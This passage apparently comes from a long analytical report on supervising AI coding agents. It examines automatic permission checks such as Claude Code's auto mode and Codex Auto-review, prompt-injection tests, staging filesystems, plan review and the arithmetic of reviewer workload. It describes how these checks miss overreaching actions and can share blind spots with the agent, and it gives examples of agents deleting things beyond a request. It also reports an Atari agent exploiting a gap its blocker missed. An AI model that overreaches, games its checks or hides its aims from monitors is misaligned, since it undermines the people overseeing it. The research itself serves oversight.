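In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user asks Claude to "clean up" a pull request, which is a set of code changes waiting for approval, and the check accepts this as permission to overwrite the code's recorded history. In the shared folder from earlier, a similar mistake would be to treat "tidy this up" as consent to destroy a colleague's comments. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the check's instructions but found no version whose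 benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Under the current documentation, the user must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous in order to clear a block, and the permission normally covers one action. Anthropic's later figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much the 17% has changed.

### Rollout and later tests

Auto mode began as an option. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview for Team plan customers on 24 March, and all users had access by 10 July. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code in August, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

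Anthropic published new evidence with the August change. In one study, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. Among sessions flagged for review, those with manual approval more often contained serious unintended harm. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% should not be read as a miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted.

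Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the check turned off, so the check could make very little difference. Auto-review, the check in Codex, had a larger effect, reducing the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to about 6%. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since that test.

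Tests by academic researchers are less favorable. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not the limits of what the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the overreaching actions that followed. Claude Code doesn't send some kinds of action to the check, and these made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did judge, the check missed 70% of the overreaching ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

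Ji and colleagues think this is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made their requests ambiguous. But Anthropic had itself reported misjudged consent as the weakness, and people often give vague instructions. They ran the test in the first days of the preview, so later versions may do better.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 682 programming tasks in which the obvious way to carry out a legitimate request would cause harm. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and 14.8% in auto mode. The share of tasks completed safely was also lower in auto mode, at 44% compared with 57%. The comparison is rough because the runs without approval used different surrounding software. The agent was a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and the check ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's default.

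Wu and colleagues argue that such checks fail because they have too little information, not because they are too lenient. A command's effect depends on the files around it as well as its wording, so a person who sees only the command has the same difficulty. The researchers' system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then shows the checking model what changed. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in check with this system, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On another set of tasks, the same checking model blocked 62% of harmless commands when it was given only the conversation, but 1% when it could also see the effects.

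### Do the agent and the check make the same mistakes?

By default, Claude Sonnet 5 checks the actions of an agent that also runs on a Claude model. If both make the same mistake about what a request means, the check is unlikely to catch it.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve, and warns that people may come to rely on AI oversight just as its failures become harder to detect. Buying the check from another company may not make its errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that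 two different kinds of AI grader made correlated errors, even when the researchers used each vendor's more capable models.

These studies concern test questions and grading, not permission to act. Anthropic's March test is more direct evidence, because the 52 overreaching actions were Claude's own. The 17% therefore includes the effect of blind spots that the agent and the check shared, but only in cases that somebody noticed.

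Defenders reply that the check has a narrower job than the agent and, in Anthropic's design, never reads the agent's justifications. Claude Code also lets users choose a different model for the check. These replies don't address an agent that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review is not a defense against this, and they recommend other monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning.

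### Who gains and who is responsible

Anthropic makes both the agent and the check, and it commissioned most of the favorable tests. It also benefits when customers leave the agent running, because longer sessions use more of the service it sells, though in August it stopped charging subscribers for the check's own computation. Vorwerck, writing for the company, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but this may be because the heaviest users adopted it first.

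OpenAI has a similar interest, and one of its figures shows how hard it is to choose a neutral standard. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that employees had approved by hand. OpenAI presents this as a sign that Auto-review rarely obstructs work, but the figure measures agreement with human approvals, which the company says people often give without understanding the command.

A vendor's interest in the result is a good reason to want outside tests, but it doesn't prove the vendor's numbers wrong, and Anthropic did publish the unflattering 17%. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands in the August study would still have gone through. He asked for more independent confirmation, and he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.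 Wu and colleagues' results, which came out two months later, support a modest version of Anthropic's claim, that the check prevents some harm but misses most of it.

Responsibility is harder to assign once the prompts are gone. If the check lets the agent delete a spreadsheet, no person decided to delete it. The manager started the session, Anthropic wrote the default rules, and her employer may have chosen the settings. Auto mode is now the default, so she may never have deliberately chosen to give up the prompts. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", and he checks each action by hand when the agent works on live systems. Zhou goes back to manual approval before Claude's code reviews reach his colleagues.

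Anthropic similarly wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This keeps people making the decisions where mistakes would do the most harm, and people who see only a few prompts are more likely to read them. But users must recognize high-stakes work before the agent starts. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches from the remote copy, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

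## The view that people should review something other than single actions

Automatic checks reduce the number of approval prompts, but a person must still answer each remaining prompt with a yes or no to a single action. Some researchers think the problem lies in asking people to judge single actions. They would keep a person in charge of the agent but change what she reviews. She might approve a plan before the work starts, a set of changes before they become permanent, or only the few actions that can't be undone. Some would also change her working conditions.

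### How approving actions can wear down the approver

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that today's agents gradually damage the abilities a reviewer needs. Part of the problem is that she is using the agent to get her own work done while also judging, at each prompt, whether the agent chose the right action, whether it is safe and what might follow from it. The manager with the shared folder wants it tidy by lunchtime, which gives her a reason to approve a deletion. To judge the deletion properly, she would have to keep in mind who uses the spreadsheet, what the agent has already moved and what it will do next.

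The other part is loss of skill. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use. When the alarm sounds, an operator who has only been watching also lacks the picture of the plant's current state that comes from running it by hand, which can take 15 to 30 minutes to build up. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire the same skills.

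She also thought monitoring could be "an impossible task". A company installs an automatic controller because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. At most, the operator can judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

A manager who sorts the folder herself every month knows which spreadsheets her colleagues rely on, but after a year of leaving the job to an agent, she may not. Automatic checks could make this worse, because someone who sees three prompts instead of 720 has seen less of the recent work when each one arrives. The comparison with a plant is limited, however, because an agent waiting for approval has already stopped, and the manager can open the spreadsheet and look. An aircraft crew has to keep flying while they work out what is wrong.

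Mitchell and colleagues add that poor reviewing could reinforce itself. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its agents on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review harder. They did not test this hypothesis. Much of their evidence for skill loss comes from other settings, including studies of students and essay writers, and from developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize as it goes.

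### Supports for the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies. Some are software features. An agent could have the reviewer record her own judgment before it shows its recommendation, ask her what evidence would change her mind, or finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Employers could introduce others, such as enforced breaks, regular practice without AI, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. Employers should also avoid choosing a reviewer who benefits when the output is approved. In the shared folder, that would mean asking a colleague to approve the deletions.

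They would also monitor the reviewers. Software could detect when reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. An employer could plant known errors, called canaries, and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training. The canaries would also help estimate what share of errors reviewers catch. The authors acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that an employer could use the data to rate staff, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

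The paper contains no experiment and calls on others to evaluate its proposals. The support for several of them comes from other kinds of work. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people think before they accepted an AI's advice reduced overreliance, although people tended to dislike the designs that did this. To support rotation, the paper cites a 1996 study of how people monitor automated systems when tasks pass between person and machine. The paper marks two of the monitoring measures as new. One tracks whether a reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether an agent's style changes as she tires.

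Bainbridge gives reasons to doubt some of these ideas. Plants had tried to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring reviewers to enter a reason for each approval could fail in the same way. She also warned against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Canaries carry that risk unless reviewers know that some errors are planted. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or providing a simulator where that was impractical. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

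### Reviewing changes before they become permanent

Like Wu and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, who built the staging filesystem YoloFS, stress that the text of a command often doesn't reveal its effects. In their example, a programmer's agent runs "cargo build", which builds a program written in the language Rust. The program relies on outside code that contains an attack. During the build, this code tries to change a settings file that runs whenever the programmer opens a terminal, and to read her SSH key, a file that lets her log in to other machines. An ordinary prompt would show her only the build command, which looks harmless.

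With YoloFS, the agent runs the command without asking. The filesystem stores the altered settings file separately and records that it replaces the original for this session. When the command finishes, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent everything the command created, changed, renamed or deleted. The agent recognizes the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and tries again with different outside code. At the end of the session, the programmer reviews the remaining changes. She can accept them, in which case YoloFS moves the staged files into place, or leave them staged for later.

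Staging cannot protect the key, because discarding the session doesn't help once an attacker has received it. YoloFS therefore pauses the program when it tries to open the key file and shows the programmer the file's location, the kind of access and the program's name. The read fails if she refuses or doesn't answer in time. She can also turn her answer into a rule for that file or folder, which then applies to every program the agent runs. She still has to decide in advance, but judging whether a build should read her login key is much easier than judging whether a build command is safe.

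The researchers ran two tests. In the first, they gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a formatting tool also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and stopped to ask the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it saw the changes and accepted them. For example, one script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took the deletion to be normal. The accepted changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

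But a program, rather than a person, answered the prompts in both tests, so neither measured how well people review the final list. That review matters most in the three projects where the agent accepted the result, because the damage looked like part of the task. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing source folder would have been easier to spot than in real work.

The second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex, which relies on a sandbox, also averaged 0.4. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS produced no prompts. Claude Code alone averaged 0.8 per task there because it prompted for most commands at the time. For files outside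 the project, the average was 0.9 with YoloFS and 1.1 without it.

These figures exclude the final review because they count only the moments when the agent could not continue without the user. If every task had ended with its own review, a YoloFS user would have had to act 1.4 times per task, more often than with ordinary prompts. Staging therefore saves effort only when one review covers many operations.

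### Approving the plan and the irreversible steps

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user reviews a plan at the start, and most later reviews are of actions that are hard to undo. If a request is unclear, the agent first asks a question. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit, send back with comments or accept. The agent takes no action on the task until she accepts. If it later decides that the plan needs to change, she must approve the new version.

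Reviewing the plan lets the user contribute knowledge the agent lacks. In one of the researchers' examples, someone asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request is clear, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger, so she can correct the plan before the agent searches the wrong site.

While the agent works, a component called the action guard determines which actions need approval. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, since it could open a menu or place an order, so a language model classifies each click. The system therefore still depends on an automatic check for a large and important class of actions.

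Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour each, with three tasks running at once, including a pizza order. Participants often edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences. Several said the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not incorporated their changes. Participants wanted approval prompts for payments, but six thought the agent did not need to ask before adding something to a shopping cart. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no. One participant noticed that the agent was not taking aquarium prices from the official website but trusted the answer anyway.

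The researchers also tested the system on 162 questions with a simulated user, a language model that had access to a human-written solution plan for each question. Accuracy was 30.3% when the agent worked alone and 51.9% with the simulated user. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, which suggests that a well-informed partner can help a great deal with few interruptions. However, the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, and a busy person might skim the plan.

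### What happened when people could edit plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested plan review with 248 online participants. They randomly divided participants into four groups, according to whether they could edit the agent's plan and whether they could correct its actions as it carried the plan out. Everyone did the same six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Three tasks started with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those of late 2026.

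| Planning | Execution | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | 3.8 | 54% |
| Automatic | User involved | 3.8 | 53% |
| User involved | Automatic | 3.6 | 47% |
| User involved | User involved | 3.7 | 56% |

The differences in correct results were not statistically significant overall, but being able to edit the plan helped in one task and did harm in another. In a currency task, the agent's plan put two purchases into one step, although the agent could take only one action per step. Nobody who had to use that plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. In an alarm task, where the plan was already correct, success was 95% and 89% in the two groups that could not edit it, and 75% and 82% in the two that could.

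Taking part in execution helped participants most when the task was to plan a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of participants got a correct result when execution was automatic, compared with 22% to 23% when they could step in. He and colleagues conclude that taking part in execution helps more consistently than taking part in planning. This gives some support to step approval, because these participants checked each action before it took effect, although they could also correct an action, which a plain yes or no doesn't allow. Participants who took part in both planning and execution reported a higher mental workload.

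Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, about 13% on average distrusted the flawed ones and about 13% distrusted the correct ones, so their trust was almost no guide to whether a plan was sound. This may be partly excusable, because one flawed plan still led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, and the flaw in the currency task broke a technical rule that participants had only just learned. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people will notice a bad plan just because it is short and in plain language.

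### Long lists, effects that cannot be staged and plans that go wrong

A review at the end of a session may be too long to read. When Zhong and colleagues tested the speed of YoloFS on the Linux operating system's code, the session ended with more than 100,000 files to commit. This added 3.5 seconds of computing time, but no person could have checked the list.

Defenders of batch review can reply that the batches should be smaller. Mitchell and colleagues suggest stopping after each logical unit of work and having software check whatever requires no human judgment. YoloFS already records changes separately for each command, so a reviewer could look closely at the deletions and skip files that the build generated. Both remedies give up some of the original advantage, because smaller batches mean more interruptions and software that filters what people review will sometimes hide an important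 change.

Staging also can't hold back a payment, and the real files can change while a batch waits for review. If the agent prepares changes on Wednesday and the manager accepts them on Friday, she may overwrite what a colleague wrote on Thursday. Zhong and colleagues leave merging work from different sessions to other tools. They suggest that databases and online services could offer the same protections as their filesystem, by showing an agent's effects, making them reversible where possible and asking before any that can't be reversed. For example, an email service could keep an agent's messages as drafts.

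An agent can also carry out a sound plan badly. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 717 tasks had a plan with the top quality rating, and about a third of them (235) still ended with a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action. Current agents would probably fail less often, but a plan to "archive old contracts" still leaves the agent to decide which contracts are old. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

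One reply is to have the agent consult the user when the plan no longer determines what to do. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agent looks for ambiguities before carrying out a plan. It asks the user about any unresolved choice with real consequences before starting work that depends on the answer. Before reporting back, it reviews any tool failures and significant departures from the plan, then checks its results. This could catch the wrong itinerary for Japan if the agent compared its choice with the request. But the agent does these reviews itself, so they offer little protection when it sees nothing wrong, as when Claude Code accepted the deleted source folder as a normal part of deployment.

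## How much reviewing step approval demands

Step approval takes some of the user's time for every proposal, unlike an agent's checks of its own work. Whether a person can do it properly therefore depends on how many proposals arrive and how long each takes to judge.

### The arithmetic of load

If an agent makes *r* requests an hour and the reviewer spends *t* seconds on each decision, reviewing takes up a share of her time equal to

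*u* = *rt* / 3,600

because an hour has 3,600 seconds. Suppose the agent tidying the shared folder makes 60 requests an hour. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured a median decision time of 16.3 seconds with a conventional approval prompt and 38.6 seconds when reviewers also saw the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps. At those speeds, 60 requests take 27% or 64% of the manager's hour. If she starts a second agent that asks as often, the share rises to 54% for a quick reviewer. A careful one would need 129%, or 77 minutes of reviewing for every hour of requests.

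These shares are probably too low. The formula requires the average decision time, which is usually higher than the median because a few slow decisions pull it up. The formula also leaves out the effect of interruptions. At one request a minute, the quick reviewer has 73% of her hour left for other work, but in pieces of about 44 seconds.

Trouble starts well before the share reaches 100%, because requests don't arrive evenly. If three come in within ten seconds, two of them have to wait, and the reviewer can clear the backlog only in time that would otherwise be free. At a load of 64% she has plenty of free time, but at 95% she has three minutes an hour, so another burst is likely to arrive before she has dealt with the last one. In the simplest standard model, where requests arrive at random and decision times vary widely, the average wait before she looks at a request is *tu*/(1 − *u*).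 As *u* approaches one, the wait grows without limit. With 38.6 seconds per decision, the model gives these figures:

| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32% | 18 seconds |
| 60 | 64% | 70 seconds |
| 80 | 86% | 3.9 minutes |
| 90 | 97% | 18 minutes |

The model assumes that requests keep coming however long the queue is. This roughly describes a small team that handles approvals for many agents across a company. An agent that works for one person stops while it waits for approval, so her queue can never be longer than the number of agents she runs. When she can't keep up, her agents sit idle. If she spends 38.6 seconds on each request, she can decide at most 93 an hour. If her first agent already makes 60, a second can add only 33 unless she decides faster.

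### How many requests an agent makes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. In each, the user gave an instruction and Claude took around ten actions on average, though sometimes more than 100. Reviewing each of the roughly 40 actions in such a session would take 11 minutes at the quick pace and 26 at the careful one. If a single instruction set off 100 actions, reviewing them would take 27 minutes at the quick pace and 64 at the careful one.

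The load is heavier for people who know the subject well, who are also the best able to judge an agent's actions. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert, each instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Experts also have more to read, since Claude wrote an average of 3,200 words per turn in their sessions, compared with 2,400 across all sessions. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the average adult reading speed at 238 words a minute, so reading the 2,400 words of an average turn would take about ten minutes.

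Few products ask for approval of every action, and which actions need approval affects the workload far more than the reviewer's speed does. The table below applies both decision times to 10,000 actions. The second and fourth rows come from OpenAI's snapshot of Codex. The row for irreversible actions uses the estimate of 0.8% from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which classified about a million actions by customers' agents according to whether they appeared to be irreversible.

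| What a person reviews | Requests | At 16.3 seconds each | At 38.6 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 45 hours | 107 hours |
| Actions outside the sandbox | 720 | 3.3 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Irreversible actions | 80 | 22 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Cases left after automatic review | 3 | 49 seconds | 1.9 minutes |

The table's figures are only rough estimates because the rows mix different agents and a Claude model made Anthropic's classification. Even so, a careful reviewer takes 2.4 times as long as a quick one, while requesting approval only for irreversible actions cuts the number of requests by a factor of 125. Most teams could spare the 51 minutes. This reduction depends on correctly identifying the irreversible actions, and someone still has to find every reversible mistake later.

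### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers faced the same problem two decades earlier. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula for the number of robots one person can operate at once, which they called fan-out. Their example is a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time, in the simplest version, is how long the user needs to get it moving again. Each robot therefore takes up a share of her time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is one divided by that share:

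agents per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The extra one is the robot she is dealing with while the others run.

An agent that has stopped for approval waits for a person, like a robot stopped at a tree. If an agent makes one request a minute and the reviewer takes 16.3 seconds per decision, the agent works for 43.7 seconds between requests. This gives a fan-out, the number of agents one reviewer can keep busy, of 3.7. With a more careful reviewer who takes 38.6 seconds per decision, the agent works for only 21.4 seconds and fan-out drops to 1.6. In whole agents, the limit falls from three to one, as the load formula implied.

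The formula gives the highest numbers for agents that seldom stop. If each agent worked for ten minutes between requests, even the careful reviewer could in theory supervise 16. But Olsen and Goodrich argue that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the user has to remember what each one was doing. They expected a team's performance to rise as robots were added and then level off once the user was overloaded. Most of the effort is mental and hard to observe, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how many robots people could run and how long each robot stayed active, then used the equation to calculate the effort.

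Neglect time can also be misleading. A slow robot takes longer to reach the next tree, so it has a long neglect time even though it gets less done. Another robot may seem to make good progress while driving into a dead end, and the user has to step in before the robot detects a problem. Likewise, an agent that seldom asks for approval has a long neglect time if one counts only its requests, even when it is sorting the wrong folder.

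Evidence is limited on when people supervising software agents start to do worse. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight of the participants usually ran three agents, most ran between two and four, and the most anyone had tried in ordinary use was eight. All of them said that coordinating and watching the agents added work. They often missed errors and requests for clarification, and returned to a session to find that it had been stuck.

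The researchers then built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention and tested it with 16 developers. Developers using it completed tasks 63% faster, supervised about one more agent at peak, and spent less effort keeping track. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A better display can therefore raise fan-out, as measured by finished work, without making people better at correcting the agents. The study doesn't establish how many agents a person can run before she starts approving bad proposals.

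### The cost of finding rare mistakes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, calculated how much human time it takes to catch every disastrous action while an agent learns. In their experiments, a program learned to play Atari video games while a person watched each frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the program was about to do something the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person blocked the move, a safe move replaced it and the program received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a second program, the blocker, on the person's decisions. The blocker then took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed.

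In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each. Agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked never stopped causing them, in Pong apparently because they kept forgetting how bad the result was.

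Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which can happen in many ways. An early blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found a way to die that the blocker didn't recognize and that earned extra points. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the blocker, which reduced deaths to one in 10,000 frames, about a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

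Saunders and colleagues estimated the cost in human time as

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

where *t* is the time per observation, *ρ* is the number of observations for each catastrophe and *N* is the number of catastrophes that the blocker needs as examples. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe and the blocker needed 120 examples, which comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred only about once in 100,000 observations. Had it been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose dangers are spread over many rooms, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching.

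The better an agent behaves, the more time a reviewer spends for each bad proposal she catches. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad and she never misses one, each catch takes 4.5 hours at 16.3 seconds per decision, or 10.7 hours at 38.6 seconds. That can still be worthwhile if the bad proposal would have destroyed a database, but almost everything she reads will be harmless.

Today's automatic checks avoid part of this work. They follow written instructions, so nobody has to label 120 disasters before using them. Testing them still requires real examples, and Anthropic had only 52 for its March 2026 test.

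### How users reduce the load

Many users stop reviewing most actions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files or send data. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

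At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. That figure includes anyone who had ever done so, so it is a poor measure of how often the prompts still appeared. More directly, 25% of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed, though some of these may have run on isolated machines where a mistake could do little damage. Anthropic published the figures to support making automatic checks the default, but they do show that many people had already abandoned step approval while it was still the standard setting.

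Zhong and colleagues found that in 80 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files, users had let the agent do everything without asking because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. We can't tell how much this habit adds to the risk without knowing how many sessions ran the same way and caused no trouble.

Users also use automatic approval more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

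That interpretation is plausible, but interruptions are a weak substitute for approval. An interruption comes after the agent has started, which may be too late to stop an email from being sent. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others came when users had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more guidance. People who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the tool and may have trusted it more from the start.

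For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee who sometimes bypassed permissions complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Taken literally, that is 360 requests an hour, which would take 98 minutes to review even at 16.3 seconds each.

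Most respondents (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Focusing on risky requests is a sensible use of limited time if people can recognize them. The figures are self-reported, and a third of respondents admitted they had become less careful over time.

Writing better rules in advance may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some had an automatic model review them, and some wrote their own rules about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to have the agent ask them at run time, and then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

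### The work besides clicking

The load formula counts only decisions. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they did much of their oversight before the agent started or after it finished. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the 17 were experienced programmers, so the study describes heavy users at well-funded companies.

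Before giving the agent a task, developers wrote instruction files that explained the project and listed things the agent must never delete. They then worked out a plan with it, sometimes writing the central piece of code themselves when the agent failed to understand. They also split large jobs into small ones they could test separately. This preparation takes time but reduces later reviewing. Developers found it hard to judge how much to explain because they couldn't always predict which obvious requirements the agent would miss.

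The developers seldom watched the agent while it worked. Some glanced at its log or noticed when a task was taking unusually long, but most never read its reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks finished too quickly to be worth watching. When something went wrong partway through, two developers found it inefficient to correct the agent, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Rejecting a step can therefore take much more of a reviewer's time than the click itself.

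Most of the effort came at the end. Developers found code they hadn't written harder to understand, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After asking for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts. A 400-line change that goes through three rounds of review can mean reading 1,200 lines. To save time, developers looked at test results instead of the code, skimmed for anything odd, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, but trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject removes the check where the developer is least able to notice a mistake.

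### Reviewing code that agents have written

A software team usually reviews an agent's code again before adding it to a shared project, even if someone has approved every command that produced it. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute and that a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person needs 3.5 to 10 minutes to read what an agent writes in one minute. Approving commands faster doesn't reduce this reading time, and running more agents adds to it.

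Code-sharing sites record how long decisions take, but not how much work goes into them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI agents' proposals for making programs run faster. Developers accepted proposals after a median of 1.2 hours, while rejections took a median of 24.3 hours. Of the 480 rejections, 37% came within a day and without a comment from any person, so the record doesn't show what was wrong with the code. Slow rejections don't always reflect careful thought either, since the agent Devin closed most of its own long-running proposals under an inactivity rule, often after nobody had replied.

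According to Salerno and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that developers accepted code changes co-written with AI faster than purely human ones, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews. The co-written changes may have been simpler or better, or people may have examined them less.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. Their median response time rose from 3.9 hours in their early reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, even as they approved a larger share. The load formula predicts a growing backlog when agents produce work faster than people can check it, and this may explain the slowdown. But reviewers may also have given routine changes a lower priority, or the agents may have started submitting them at different times of day. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, notes that the time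 until the first approval also often includes hours when nothing was ready to review, because developers open a proposed change before the code is finished.

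## How often the agent should stop and ask

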